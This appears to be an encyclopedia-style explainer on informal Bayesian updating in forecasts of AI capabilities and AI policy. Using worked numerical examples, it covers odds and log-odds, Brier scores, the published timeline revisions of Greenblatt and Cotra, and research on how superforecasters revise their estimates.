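# Informal Bayesian updating in forecasts about AI capabilities and policy

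## Bayes' rule and forecasts about AI

Informal Bayesian updating is the practice of revising a rough probability as evidence comes in, following the logic of Bayes' rule but without a statistical model. People who forecast AI progress or AI laws do this often. A forecaster might raise a 20% estimate to 30% after a new model beats expectations, or lower one to 15% after a bill stalls in committee. Bayes' rule is a theorem of probability theory that goes back to an essay by the eighteenth-century British cleric Thomas Bayes. It is hard to apply to AI because forecasters can measure almost none of the formula's inputs.

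In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began a recurring survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). One early question was how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030. These are seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each, and mathematicians had solved one by 2025. The respondents in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) included 277 experts and 58 superforecasters, people with top records in past forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. The median expert gave 20.4% and the median superforecaster 20.5%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

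In August 2026 Anthropic reported a surprising result. An unreleased version of its model Claude had made progress on a question related to the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems. The hypothesis is that all the non-trivial zeros of a certain function (points where it equals zero) lie on a single line. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of them do. Claude raised that bound to 67.2%, though Anthropic did not expect the same techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis. How much should this result have changed the forecast of someone who had put the probability at 20%?

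### The rule in two forms

Write H for the claim that AI will help solve a Prize Problem by 2030, and E for the evidence, here the August result. The probability of H before the forecaster takes E into account is the prior, P(H). The probability afterwards is the posterior, P(H|E), read as "the probability of H given E". Between them stand two likelihoods: how probable the evidence would be if H were true, P(E|H), and how probable it would be if H were false, P(E|not H). In its probability form, Bayes' rule is:

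P(H|E) = P(H) × P(E|H) / [P(H) × P(E|H) + P(not H) × P(E|not H)]

In Bayes' rule, the numerator is the probability that the claim is true and the evidence appears, and the denominator is the probability that the evidence appears, whether or not the claim is true.

Suppose the forecaster thinks a result like Claude's had a 30% chance of appearing by August 2026 if AI is on course to help solve a Prize Problem by 2030, and a 10% chance if it is not. Both figures are invented for the example. The numerator is then 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06, and the denominator is 0.06 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.14. The forecaster's probability that AI is on course therefore rises from 20% to 0.06 / 0.14, or about 43%.

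The odds form gets to the same place with less work. Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 20% is odds of 1:4. The likelihood ratio is the likelihood under one hypothesis divided by the likelihood under its rival, here 30% over 10%, or 3. The rule becomes:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Multiplying odds of 1:4 by 3 gives odds of 3:4, and 3 / (3 + 4) is again about 43%. Arbital's *Introduction to Bayes' rule*, part of an online reference work on mathematics and AI alignment, uses the same numbers in a medical example, where one patient in five is sick and a test comes back positive for 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy. A positive result from a test with rates of 45% and 15% would be equally strong evidence, since only the ratio counts. A forecaster therefore doesn't have to decide how probable Claude's result was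 in absolute terms, only how much more probable it was on one view of the future than on the other. Forecasters can multiply the odds again for each further piece of evidence, or add if they work on a logarithmic scale.

If the two likelihoods are equal, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 1:4, however impressive the evidence is. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, looked at what might convince forecasters that AI progress was about to speed up sharply. Both experts and superforecasters discounted better-than-human scores on a benchmark of day-long research tasks, because many of them expected such scores by 2027 anyway.

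With either form of the rule, it is easy to confuse P(E|H) with P(H|E). A forecaster who reasons "if AI were about to crack one of these problems, this is just what we would see" has estimated the first but may take it for the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives an example in which the two differ widely. Of the Americans who died in 2000, 57% were 75 or older, but an American of that age had only an 8.2% chance of dying that year. Being 75 or older is strong evidence, because it is about ten times as common among those who died as among those who lived. But the base rate, which here is the death rate in the whole population, was below 0.9%, so even a roughly tenfold increase leaves the probability low.

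### What makes the updating informal

A doctor can look up how often a test catches a disease and how often it gives a false alarm. Scientists often design experiments so that everyone can agree on the likelihoods, and any disagreement about the result then comes from different priors. AI forecasters have no comparable source of likelihoods. They can't count how often a laboratory's model improves a bound on the Riemann hypothesis across many similar cases, so the 30% and 10% above come from judgment, like the 20% before them. The updating is "informal" because the numbers are rough or unstated, no statistical model links the data to the claim, and a person supplies every input.

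Forecasters often update without showing any arithmetic. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* is an essay on software engineering (SWE) whose author had raised their expectations of AI. Two new models, Opus 4.5 and Codex 5.2, had performed well above the author's expectations, but the author did not update much on this because some models are bound to be large jumps. The author updated more when the next model, Opus 4.6, beat expectations again. This reasoning resembles a likelihood comparison, though it includes no explicit ratio. A single large jump is fairly probable even if the underlying trend has not changed, but a second one straight after it is less so.

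Dan Mayland, the superforecaster whom the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed about the Prize Problem question, described "weighing probabilities in my head". The largest influence on his answer was a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in early 2025 that the company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Mayland had to judge whether this was hype, which in Bayesian terms meant asking how likely a chief executive would be to say this if his company were nowhere near a solution. His forecast for 2030 was 40%, about twice the panel's median. He guessed that some of the others had never seen the remark, and people who all follow Bayes' rule can still reach very different probabilities if they have read different things.

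### Kinds of forecast

The Prize Problem question is whether an event will happen by a given date, and the answer is a single probability. Policy questions very often take this form. In the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates …*, a crowd of forecasters estimated the probability that a federal law regulating AI would pass before January 1, 2026. Their final forecast was 1%, and no such law passed.

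Other questions have numerical answers. In April and May 2026, LEAP asked experts for the longest time horizon that any AI model would reach by the end of the year. METR defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate, in this case 80%. The median expert answered 3.4 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). A similar policy question would be what share of Americans will name AI as the country's most important issue in a poll at the end of the year. A good answer gives a range as well as a median, for example a median of 2% with a 20% chance that the share exceeds 7%.

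Bayes' rule also applies to quantities. Each possible value is a hypothesis, and evidence shifts weight towards the values that made it more probable. Some evidence rules out values entirely. The best 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. On May 8, with the survey still running, METR published a measurement of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Since the question was about the longest horizon reached by December, this measurement ruled out every answer below that figure with more than seven months of the year left.

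An arrival-year question names an event, and forecasters estimate when it will happen. Participants in the same survey estimated when a model would complete tasks of eight hours or more with an 80% success rate. The median expert gave even odds that this would happen in 2030 or earlier, the median superforecaster in 2028 or earlier, and the median member of the public in 2037 or earlier. A policy example is *When will a national law be in force in the US*, a question on the prediction market Manifold about a law imposing safety requirements on the training or deployment of AI models. Its possible answers include "After 2030 or never".

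That last word matters, because an arrival year can conceal a good deal of doubt about whether the event will arrive at all. LEAP asked its panel about artificial general intelligence, which it defined roughly as a system that outdoes the top tenth of professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists and, supposing that they did, a median year of 2050. It is tempting to read this as even odds by 2050. But half of 80% is 40%, so the probability by 2050 is nearer two in five. (The sum is approximate, since the two medians may come from different people.)

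### Terms, calibration and the Brier score

Forecasters can't learn from a forecast that nobody can mark right or wrong. Forecasting platforms therefore attach resolution criteria to each question, which set how and when it closes. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* call these criteria the backbone of a question. *'Operationalizable' questions* recommends a test proposed by Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose tournaments produced the first superforecasters: could a genuine clairvoyant give the question a definite answer? "Will the US decline as a world power?" fails this test. So did a 2016 bet, described by Rethink Priorities, on whether restaurants would regularly sell a cultured animal product for less than $100. When the bet fell due at the end of 2021, it was unclear what "regularly", "sell" or even "restaurant" meant, and the matter went to an arbiter.

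In AI policy, a forecast can depend on the question's exact terms. The RAND question required a bill that explicitly named AI and created binding requirements, and it excluded executive orders. Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*, which covers 2026, can be satisfied by an executive order. It stood at 21% in July of that year, with 820 forecasters. Some of the gap between the 1% and the 21% could reflect a real difference in opinion, but the two groups were answering different questions. A reader who saw both figures under a heading like "US to regulate AI" might think that opinion had shifted dramatically.

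The Prize Problem forecast is still unresolved, even though a proof developed with AI has been confirmed. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis developed with Claude and written so that the proof-checking program Lean could verify it. Independent checkers confirmed it the next day. As of November 23, MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems* listed the hypothesis as solved, while the Clay Mathematics Institute still listed it as "active". By Mayland's reading, the LEAP question depends on the institute's verdict. The institute will not consider a solution until at least two years after publication in a qualifying outlet, and it also requires general acceptance among mathematicians. For the Poincaré conjecture, the one problem solved earlier, the last preprints appeared in 2003 and the award came in 2010.

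Mayland suspected that this condition was lowering the panel's forecasts. If so, the update from 20% to 43% needs to be reconsidered. Someone who gave AI a 40% chance of producing a solution in time, and the institute a 50% chance of recognising it by the deadline, would also have answered 20%. The August result is relevant to AI's chance of producing a solution, but hardly at all to how quickly the institute would recognise one.

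Once questions close, one of two common ways to judge the forecaster is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of the claims a well-calibrated person puts at 80%, about 80% come true. Judging calibration takes many questions because a single outcome provides very little evidence. If the August forecaster had said 43% and the event had then happened, that would not have made 43% wrong.

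The Brier score puts a number on each forecast. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), averaged over questions, and lower is better. For the forecaster who started at 20% and moved to 43%:

- Event happens: (0.20 − 1)² = 0.64 before the update, (0.43 − 1)² = 0.32 after it.
- Event does not happen: (0.20 − 0)² = 0.04 before the update, (0.43 − 0)² = 0.18 after it.

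Updating from 20% to 43% roughly halves the penalty if the event happens and more than quadruples it if it doesn't. Forecasters can't lower their expected penalty by reporting a number they don't believe. A forecaster who believes 43% expects a penalty of about 0.25 from reporting 43% and about 0.30 from reporting 20%.

The RAND crowd gave a federal AI law a 1% chance of passing in 2025 and earned a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.0001, but the question may have been easy. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that even a 100% hit rate is unimpressive if the questions are about whether the sun will rise. Scores are most useful for comparing people who answered the same questions.

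### Four positions

People who accept all of this still disagree about how much of it a forecaster should do. Some want forecasters to write down prior odds and a likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence, much as Arbital does for the medical test. Many superforecasters prefer to revise by judgment, often and in small steps, and seldom state a likelihood ratio. Modellers prefer to put their assumptions into a spreadsheet or simulation, so that they can update the forecast by changing an input when a new measurement arrives. Some critics decline to give probabilities at all. They argue that nobody has a sound basis for one when the future of AI is so unprecedented, and that a precise figure only makes a guess look like knowledge.

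## The case for doing the arithmetic explicitly

The case for writing the numbers down comes mostly from the rationalist community, a loose circle of writers and readers who try to reason by the rules of probability and who took an early interest in AI. In Read the Sequences' *Update Yourself Incrementally*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essays gave the community much of its vocabulary, complains that people treat debate as war and won't grant the other side a single point. Someone who rightly believes that a coin lands heads 95% of the time should still expect a tail about once in twenty throws, and when it comes, should lower their confidence and keep watching. If the rival view is that the coin is fair, a tail divides the odds on the biased coin by ten (5% against 50%). Each head multiplies those odds by 1.9, so four more heads make up the loss.

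Doing the arithmetic also stops people from counting only the evidence they like. The forecaster who would go from 20% to 43% after seeing Claude's August result thought the result had a 14% chance of appearing. If it had not appeared, the same inputs would have required a drop to about 16%. The two possible posteriors, weighted by their chances, average 20%. This is conservation of expected evidence, the rule that a present probability must equal the weighted average of the probabilities one might hold later. A forecaster who plans to raise an estimate on good news and leave it alone otherwise breaks that rule.

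In the Cold Takes essay *Bayesian Mindset* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, quotes a US House debate about a spending bill to show how probabilities could clarify a disagreement. One side talks about families in need and the other about the wages of future generations. A listener can't tell whether they disagree about what the bill would do or about whose welfare matters more. If both sides had to give probabilities for the bill's effects, listeners could see where they disagreed about those effects and check later whose predictions were closer.

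Scott Alexander defends using numbers that have no data behind them. The Slate Star Codex essay *If It's Worth Doing, It's Worth Doing With Made-Up Statistics* (2013) describes a class on Bayes' theorem in which the teacher supposed that a computer had a 5% chance of breaking down each month. A student objected that this wasn't the chance of their computer breaking down. Alexander answers that a made-up model is still worth running "to notice where our intuitions are going wrong". A doctor who doesn't know how accurate a test is, but can guess to within a factor of ten, will often do better by applying Bayes' rule to the guess than by relying on intuition.

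### From a vague claim to a number

The first step is to word the claim so that someone can settle it. Karnofsky turns "This bill is bad for America" into a prediction that the bill will lead to a debt crisis, a recession or inflation above 3% within two years. AI companies' claims often need similar rewording. In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House's science office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with intellectual abilities at or above those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disputed this in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, but first restated it specifically enough that a reader could later call it false.

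Next the forecaster lists the competing hypotheses, which together should cover every possibility. "Not H" often includes several different futures. If H is that AI progress will speed up sharply, the alternatives include steady progress and a stall, and a mediocre new model is more likely under a stall than under steady progress.

To set the prior, Karnofsky suggests imagining a ticket that pays $100 if the claim comes true and nothing if it doesn't. The most a forecaster would pay for the ticket and the least they would accept for it mark the ends of a range. For fully self-driving cars on sale by 2030, he would not have paid $80 or sold for $20, so he started at 50% before doing any research.

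Next, the forecaster estimates how probable the evidence is under each rival hypothesis, preferably before seeing it, and multiplies that hypothesis's prior by the estimate. Most of the skill lies in making these estimates, which can go wrong in several ways. Finally, the forecaster halves and doubles each input to see how much the answer changes. Rough values are usually good enough for inputs that barely change the answer, and the forecaster should spend more time on those that change it a lot.

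### Log-odds and the weight of evidence

Few people can multiply several likelihood ratios in their heads. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log(posterior odds) = log(prior odds) + log(likelihood ratio)

The logarithm of the odds is called the log-odds. The British statistician I. J. Good, who worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes in the Second World War, used the name "weight of evidence" for the last term. Turing and Good measured it in decibans:

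weight of evidence = 10 × log₁₀(likelihood ratio)

A likelihood ratio of 1 has a weight of 0 decibans, a ratio of 2 has a weight of about 3, and a ratio of 10 has a weight of 10. Evidence against the claim has a negative weight. I. J. Good thought that one deciban, enough to move a probability from 50% to about 56%, was roughly the smallest difference a person could feel. In the Prize Problem example, a prior of 20% is −6.0 decibans and a likelihood ratio of 3 adds 4.8. The total of −1.2 decibans corresponds to a probability of 43%, as before.

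It can be hard to tell from percentages how much evidence a change of mind requires. Raising a bill's chance of passing from 1% to 10% takes as much evidence as raising it from 50% to 92%. Each is a shift of just over 10 decibans, which requires evidence about eleven times more likely to appear if the bill will pass than if it won't. A sympathetic remark from one senator is unlikely to be that strong.

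Forecasters can add the weights of different pieces of evidence only if each weight takes into account the evidence already counted. Two news stories about the same benchmark score do not provide twice as much evidence as one.

### A worked case: Greenblatt in August 2025

In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Redwood Research, 2025), Greenblatt recalls thinking at the start of the year that AI progress might soon become very fast. Companies were scaling up reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and had perhaps not yet tried hard to apply it to software engineering. Very fast progress might have meant a time horizon of 8 hours by August, with models succeeding half the time at tasks that take people 8 hours.

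Shortly before OpenAI released GPT-5, Greenblatt wrote down what to expect from it in *Should we update against seeing relatively fast AI progress in 2025*. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had a time horizon of 1.5 hours. At the recent pace, that would double to 3 hours in four months, but Greenblatt's median forecast for GPT-5 was slightly lower, at 2.75 hours. A horizon above 6 hours would point to fast progress that was likely to continue. A disappointing result would be harder to recognise, because it is hard to distinguish a 2-hour horizon from a 3-hour one using METR's tests.

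GPT-5's time horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes. Over 2025 as a whole, time horizons doubled about every 135 days, compared with about 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically. That was faster than before but much slower than hypothesized. At 135 days per doubling, getting from GPT-5's horizon to 8 hours would take another eight months.

Greenblatt's forecast concerned the full automation of AI research and development (R&D). The probability that it would happen by the start of 2029 went from about 25% at the beginning of the year to about 15%. For the start of 2033 it went from about 50% to 45%. Subtracting one figure from the other gives probabilities for three periods:

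| Full automation arrives | Start of 2025 | August 2025 | New ÷ old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 25% | 15% | 0.6 |
| 2029 to 2032 | 25% | 30% | 1.2 |
| 2033 or later, or never | 50% | 55% | 1.1 |

By Bayes' rule, the last column is proportional to how probable the evidence was under each hypothesis. So Greenblatt in effect treated the year's results as half as probable if automation comes before 2029 as if it comes in the following four years. The middle period's probability grew by the largest factor, which fits the essay's reasoning that the year had made both a sudden leap and an imminent leveling off less likely.

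For the 2029 forecast alone, the odds fell from 1:3 to 15:85. That implies a likelihood ratio of 0.53, or −2.8 decibans. Greenblatt did not publish the likelihoods behind this, but it is possible to invent some that give the same result:

- 30% is the prior probability that scaled-up reinforcement learning was about to bring very fast progress.
- 10% is the probability of the year's actual results if it was, and 60% if it wasn't.
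- 55% is the probability of full automation by 2029 if very fast progress was coming, and 12% if it wasn't.

These inputs give a starting forecast of 0.30 × 0.55 + 0.70 × 0.12, or 25%. The likelihood ratio for very fast progress is 10% over 60%, or one sixth, which lowers the odds of very fast progress from 3:7 to 1:14 and its probability to just under 7%. The new forecast is 0.067 × 0.55 + 0.933 × 0.12, or 15%. The evidence against very fast progress is almost 8 decibans, but the 2029 forecast falls by less than 3 decibans because automation could also arrive by 2029 without a leap in 2025.

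The next table shows how the 15% changes when the odds for one input are halved or doubled. It uses odds because doubling a probability of 55% would give an impossible 110%.

| Illustrative input | Value | Forecast if halved | Forecast if doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior for very fast progress | 30% | 13% | 17% |
| Likelihood ratio | 1/6 | 13% | 17% |
| Automation by 2029, given very fast progress | 55% | 14% | 16% |
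| Automation by 2029, without it | 12% | 10% | 24% |

The 15% depends mainly on the chance of full automation by 2029 if progress stays roughly on its recent course, so disputing how surprising GPT-5 was would change it little. Redwood Research gives Greenblatt's reasons for keeping this chance low. AI would first have to complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability. He gave that only about a 25% chance of happening by the start of 2028, because the length of tasks AI can complete would have to double every 96 days. Automating research engineering would probably take more than another year, and automating the rest of AI research might then take three months to a year and a half.

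### How the forecast moved back

By April 2026, Greenblatt's probability of full automation by the end of 2028, the same deadline, had risen from about 15% to a little under 30%. A footnote in the essay for Redwood Research puts it at "perhaps 26%". Moving from 15% to 26% implies a likelihood ratio of about 2, or 3 decibans in favour. The earlier update was 2.8 decibans against, so Greenblatt's estimate was back almost exactly where it had been at the start of 2025.

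Some of the reasons concerned the input in the last row of the table. Greenblatt had expected time horizons on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks. They were about twenty times as long, and possibly over a hundred. Progress on these tasks also looked superexponential, with each doubling taking less time than the one before, and this had begun earlier than Greenblatt's median forecast. Greenblatt describes the fourfold estimate as a clear error, and could identify it because the earlier predictions were in writing.

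The same month, Greenblatt said in advance how much a forecast would change if a productivity claim proved true. Anthropic had reported a survey in which its staff estimated that the Mythos model made them about four times as productive. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt took this to mean that AI was as useful as having everyone work four times as fast, and guessed that the true figure was nearer 1.55. If it really were four, the median wait for "AI R&D parity" would fall from five years to about two and a half. Parity is the point at which a company would do better to fire all its human AI researchers than to go back to the AI of 2020. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) cites Greenblatt's latest published figure, a private estimate of 1.7, which is higher than before but far below the four that would have halved the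 wait.

### An earlier example: Cotra in 2022

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, published an itemised revision three years before Greenblatt's. In 2020 she gave transformative AI, meaning AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution, about a 15% chance of arriving by 2036 and a median date of around 2050. In 2022 she raised the chance to 35% and moved the median to about 2040. The change in the 2036 forecast implies a likelihood ratio of 3, or 4.8 decibans.

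Cotra listed her reasons separately. Deep learning had kept improving with scale, without a major counterexample, and some progress had been surprisingly fast. She had also lowered her bar for what counts as transformative and come to think that training on short tasks might be enough. The last two reasons are changes in her definitions and assumptions, so not all of the factor of 3 reflects the strength of new evidence from those two years.

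One reader soon pointed out that Cotra's list omitted Chinchilla, a 2022 result showing that developers should train models of a given size on much more data than they had been using. Another noticed that if transformative AI had not arrived by 2036, her figures implied a 23% chance of it arriving in the next four years: (50% − 35%) / (100% − 35%). The reader thought this was high. Cotra had never stated the 23%, and readers could not have calculated it from a phrase like "probably by the 2040s".

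Cotra's forecasts for 2026 show how quickly a written number can prove wrong. On January 14 she gave a median of 24 hours for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. In February METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at around 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) gives her new guess of over 100 hours. She had also given a 10% chance that AI R&D would be fully automated in 2026. Other forecasters told her this seemed a bit high, but after the February result she thought it was about right.

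### Same evidence, different forecasts

People who agree on the strength of new evidence can still make different forecasts if they started from different probabilities. In *Import AI 455* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the probability of AI R&D with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. Greenblatt put the probability of nearly the same event at about 26%. If Clark had judged the new evidence as Greenblatt did, at two to one in favour, he would have had to start at 43% to end up at 60%, whereas Greenblatt started at 15%. The two would have been 6.3 decibans apart both before and after the evidence.

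Enough shared evidence can still bring Clark's and Greenblatt's percentages close together. Another 20 decibans in favour would take Clark to 99% and Greenblatt to 97%.

In early 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who forecast AI progress together, both moved up their estimates of when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, which left them still about two years apart. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives a single list of reasons for both changes, including faster progress on METR's tasks and the growing use of coding agents.

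Forecasters who write down their numbers can at least see where a gap between their forecasts comes from. Greenblatt traced much of the disagreement with Kokotajlo in 2025 to one input: the probability that superexponential growth would make time horizons start doubling twice as fast as Greenblatt expected (every 170 days) before AI could reliably do month-long tasks. Greenblatt thought this was 10% or 15% likely and put Kokotajlo's figure at about 35%. The two could then argue about that input, and the 2026 results on easily checked software tasks were evidence about it.

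### False precision

The obvious complaint about a figure like 26% is that nobody can tell a 26% chance of automated AI research from a 24% one. The second digit suggests a measurement, and there has been no measurement. (Some critics go further and say that there is no basis even for the first digit.)

Greenblatt accepts that the numbers are unstable, having changed them noticeably in a single week just by thinking more. In an essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt still defends keeping the extra digit, arguing that rounding every forecast to the nearest 5% or 10% would probably make the forecasts slightly worse on average. This is plausible, but Greenblatt offers it tentatively and doesn't test it.

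Alexander replies to critics in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* that a probability does not have to express how much its owner knows. Someone might give 50% to heads on a coin they have examined carefully, and 50% to a win by one of two candidates they have never heard of. Because they know more about the coin, another toss would barely change the first figure, while one opinion poll could shift the second a long way. Forecasters who want readers to know how firm a number is can tell them, or publish the results of halving and doubling the inputs. In the illustrative version of Greenblatt's forecast, that would mean reporting 15% with a range from 10% to 24%.

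In Cold Takes, Karnofsky warns about "modesty probabilities", where people say 1% or 10% about something they think almost impossible because they don't know how to justify a lower number. Readers can easily mistake such a figure for a real estimate. He also calls the approach an early-stage idea with "a thin track record", and says he has rarely seen anyone use Bayes' rule explicitly on questions like these. Greenblatt and Cotra didn't use it in full either. Both published their probabilities before and after updating, with reasons, but neither gave a likelihood for each piece of evidence. Readers can calculate the overall ratio from their figures, but can't tell how much of it came from new evidence and how much from rethinking the old.

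## Small revisions by judgment, and how well non-specialists make them

Like Greenblatt and Cotra, many of the forecasters with the best measured records leave out most of the arithmetic. Most of what researchers know about those forecasters comes from work that Philip Tetlock began in the 1980s, after he noticed how often respected analysts of the Cold War disagreed. He collected specialists' predictions and waited to see which came true. The specialists were barely better than "dart-throwing chimps", as the columnist Tim Harford puts it in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026).

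Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, also a psychologist, later led the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers for a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, and won. In the book *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner describe the best of these volunteers as numerate people who often knew Bayes' theorem but seldom calculated with it. They applied it informally, changing their forecasts often and by amounts that roughly matched the strength of the news. Such a forecaster might raise the estimated chance of an AI bill passing from 12% to 14% after a friendly hearing, then lower it to 11% when a co-sponsor drops out.

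### Four years of forecasts

In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) tested whether forecasters who revise in small steps are more accurate. Their dataset contained more than 400,000 forecasts on 481 questions, mostly geopolitical, from tournament seasons between 2011 and 2015. A typical question stayed open for about three months, and forecasters could revise at any time. The main analysis covers 515 people who worked alone and had revised their forecasts on at least ten questions.

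Suppose a forecaster gives a 25% chance that Bashar al-Assad will lose power in Syria by a certain date, later enters 25% again, then moves to 45% and finally to 9%. The researchers would record a frequency of three, because the forecaster gave three different forecasts. The magnitude would be 28 percentage points, the average of the 20-point and 36-point moves. The confirmation rate would be 25%, because one of the four forecasts repeated the one before.

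Each of these habits predicted accuracy. The researchers split every person's questions at random, measured the habits on one half and accuracy on the other, and repeated this with 50 different splits. The table shows the Brier scores their model predicts for an untrained forecaster who is average in other respects. The tournament's Brier scores are double those defined earlier, so they run from 0 to 2. An average forecaster here scores 0.36.

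| Habit | Low value (Brier score) | High value (Brier score) |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts per question | 1.1 (0.39) | 2.8 (0.33) |
| Average size of a revision | 10 points (0.33) | 31 points (0.39) |
| Share of forecasts that repeat the last one | 1% (0.35) | 37% (0.37) |

(Low and high mean one standard deviation below and above the average.)

People who later became superforecasters, and worked in teams from then on, made 5.1 forecasts per question with an average revision of 11 points, compared with 2.0 forecasts and 20 points for the main group.

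The habits were also very stable. Someone who revised often on one set of questions nearly always did so on another (a correlation of 0.98), and the size of people's revisions was slightly more consistent than their accuracy. Atanasov and colleagues suggest using the habits to spot good forecasters before their questions close. This would be useful for AI forecasts, because nobody can score a median of 2050 for decades.

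Frequent revisers and small revisers did well for different reasons. Frequent revisers knew more about politics, scored higher on open-mindedness and clicked on more news links. Their first forecasts were no better than anyone else's, but their last ones were much better. Small revisers did no more work than other people, but they scored higher on tests of abstract reasoning and their first forecasts were unusually good.

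### Why smaller is not a recipe

Atanasov and colleagues tested whether forecasters should make smaller revisions by recalculating everyone's forecasts with smaller or larger ones. Cutting every revision by 30% made the final forecasts up to 4% worse. Enlarging them by 20% to 30% made the final forecasts only 0.3% better, and about 65% of participants would have gained from larger revisions. Small revisions were mostly a sign that the first forecast had needed little correction.

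Measuring revisions in percentage points probably strengthens the link. A forecaster who starts at 5% on an event that never happens can move down by at most five points, however much evidence comes in. Someone who starts at 50% has to move down 50 points to reach zero, and will appear in the data as someone who makes large revisions.

The results also depend on the mix of questions. When a question had a clear status quo, the status quo held 77% of the time, which suits forecasters who start close to it and move gradually. Small revisers still tended to do better on questions that ended in change or where timing was irrelevant, but the link was weak enough that it could be chance. Atanasov and colleagues caution that the results may not carry over to fields such as clinical trials, where data arrive in a few highly informative steps. Data on AI sometimes arrive this way too. In May 2026,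 METR's measurement of Mythos doubled the longest known 80% time horizon in a single day, and a forecaster who moved only two or three points out of habit would have updated too little.

### An hour of training

Correlations can't show whether people can learn to do this, but the tournament also included an experiment. At the start of each season, the organisers randomly assigned about half the participants to a course lasting roughly an hour. Atanasov's Scientific American article, *How the Best Forecasters Predict Events Such as Election Outcomes*, describes two of its lessons. One was to average two polls that disagree about who is ahead instead of choosing a favourite. The other was to count how often the mid-October leader won in the last ten elections before looking at what is special about the current one. Nobody told the trainees to make smaller revisions.

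Training improved accuracy by about 8% to 10% in each of the four seasons. In the group that Atanasov and colleagues studied, trained forecasters' revisions were 12% smaller than those of untrained forecasters (19 points instead of 22). Trained forecasters also revised 15% more often, although that difference could be due to chance.

People were assigned to the course at random, so the course very likely caused the gain in accuracy, but how it did so is less clear. Atanasov and colleagues estimate that smaller revisions account for 29% of the effect, with a confidence interval from 9% to 55%, and conclude that they helped to produce the better scores. But the size of the revisions was not randomly assigned. A forecaster who learns to start from a base rate will have a better first forecast and less to correct afterwards, so the smaller revisions could be a by-product of better first forecasts.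 The recalculated forecasts support this explanation, since shrinking the revisions and changing nothing else made accuracy worse.

### Neglected base rates and timid updates

The tournament's volunteers had a degree or were about to get one, practised for months and could see their scores. Psychologists have long doubted that people without this practice can update sensibly.

One of their best-known examples comes from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. A cab hits a pedestrian at night in a city where 85% of the cabs are green and 15% are blue. A witness says the cab was blue. Tests show that in such light the witness gets either colour right 80% of the time. How likely is it that the cab was blue? Bayes' rule gives:

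0.15 × 0.80 / (0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20) = 0.12 / 0.29 ≈ 41%

The most common answer is 80%, the witness's accuracy. People who give it ignore how rare blue cabs are, an error called base-rate neglect. A forecaster makes the same mistake by giving an AI bill an 80% chance of passing because a reporter who is right 80% of the time expects it to pass, without asking how many such bills ever do. However, Atanasov and colleagues cite the psychologist Jonathan Koehler, who argued that people may be right to ignore a base rate that is ambiguous or unstable. Many base rates for AI are both ambiguous and unstable.

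In other experiments people err the opposite way. In the 1960s the psychologist Ward Edwards asked people to imagine two bags of poker chips, one with 70% red chips and 30% blue, the other with the proportions reversed. Someone picks a bag at random and draws twelve chips, putting each one back before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue. People typically put the probability that this is the mostly red bag between 70% and 80%, but the correct answer is 97%. Each red chip multiplies the odds by 7/3 and each blue chip divides them by the same amount, so four of the reds cancel the blues and the other four multiply the odds by about 30. Someone who says 75% has treated evidence with a likelihood ratio of 30 as if the ratio were 3. Edwards used the term "conservatism" for this tendency to revise in the right direction but not far enough.

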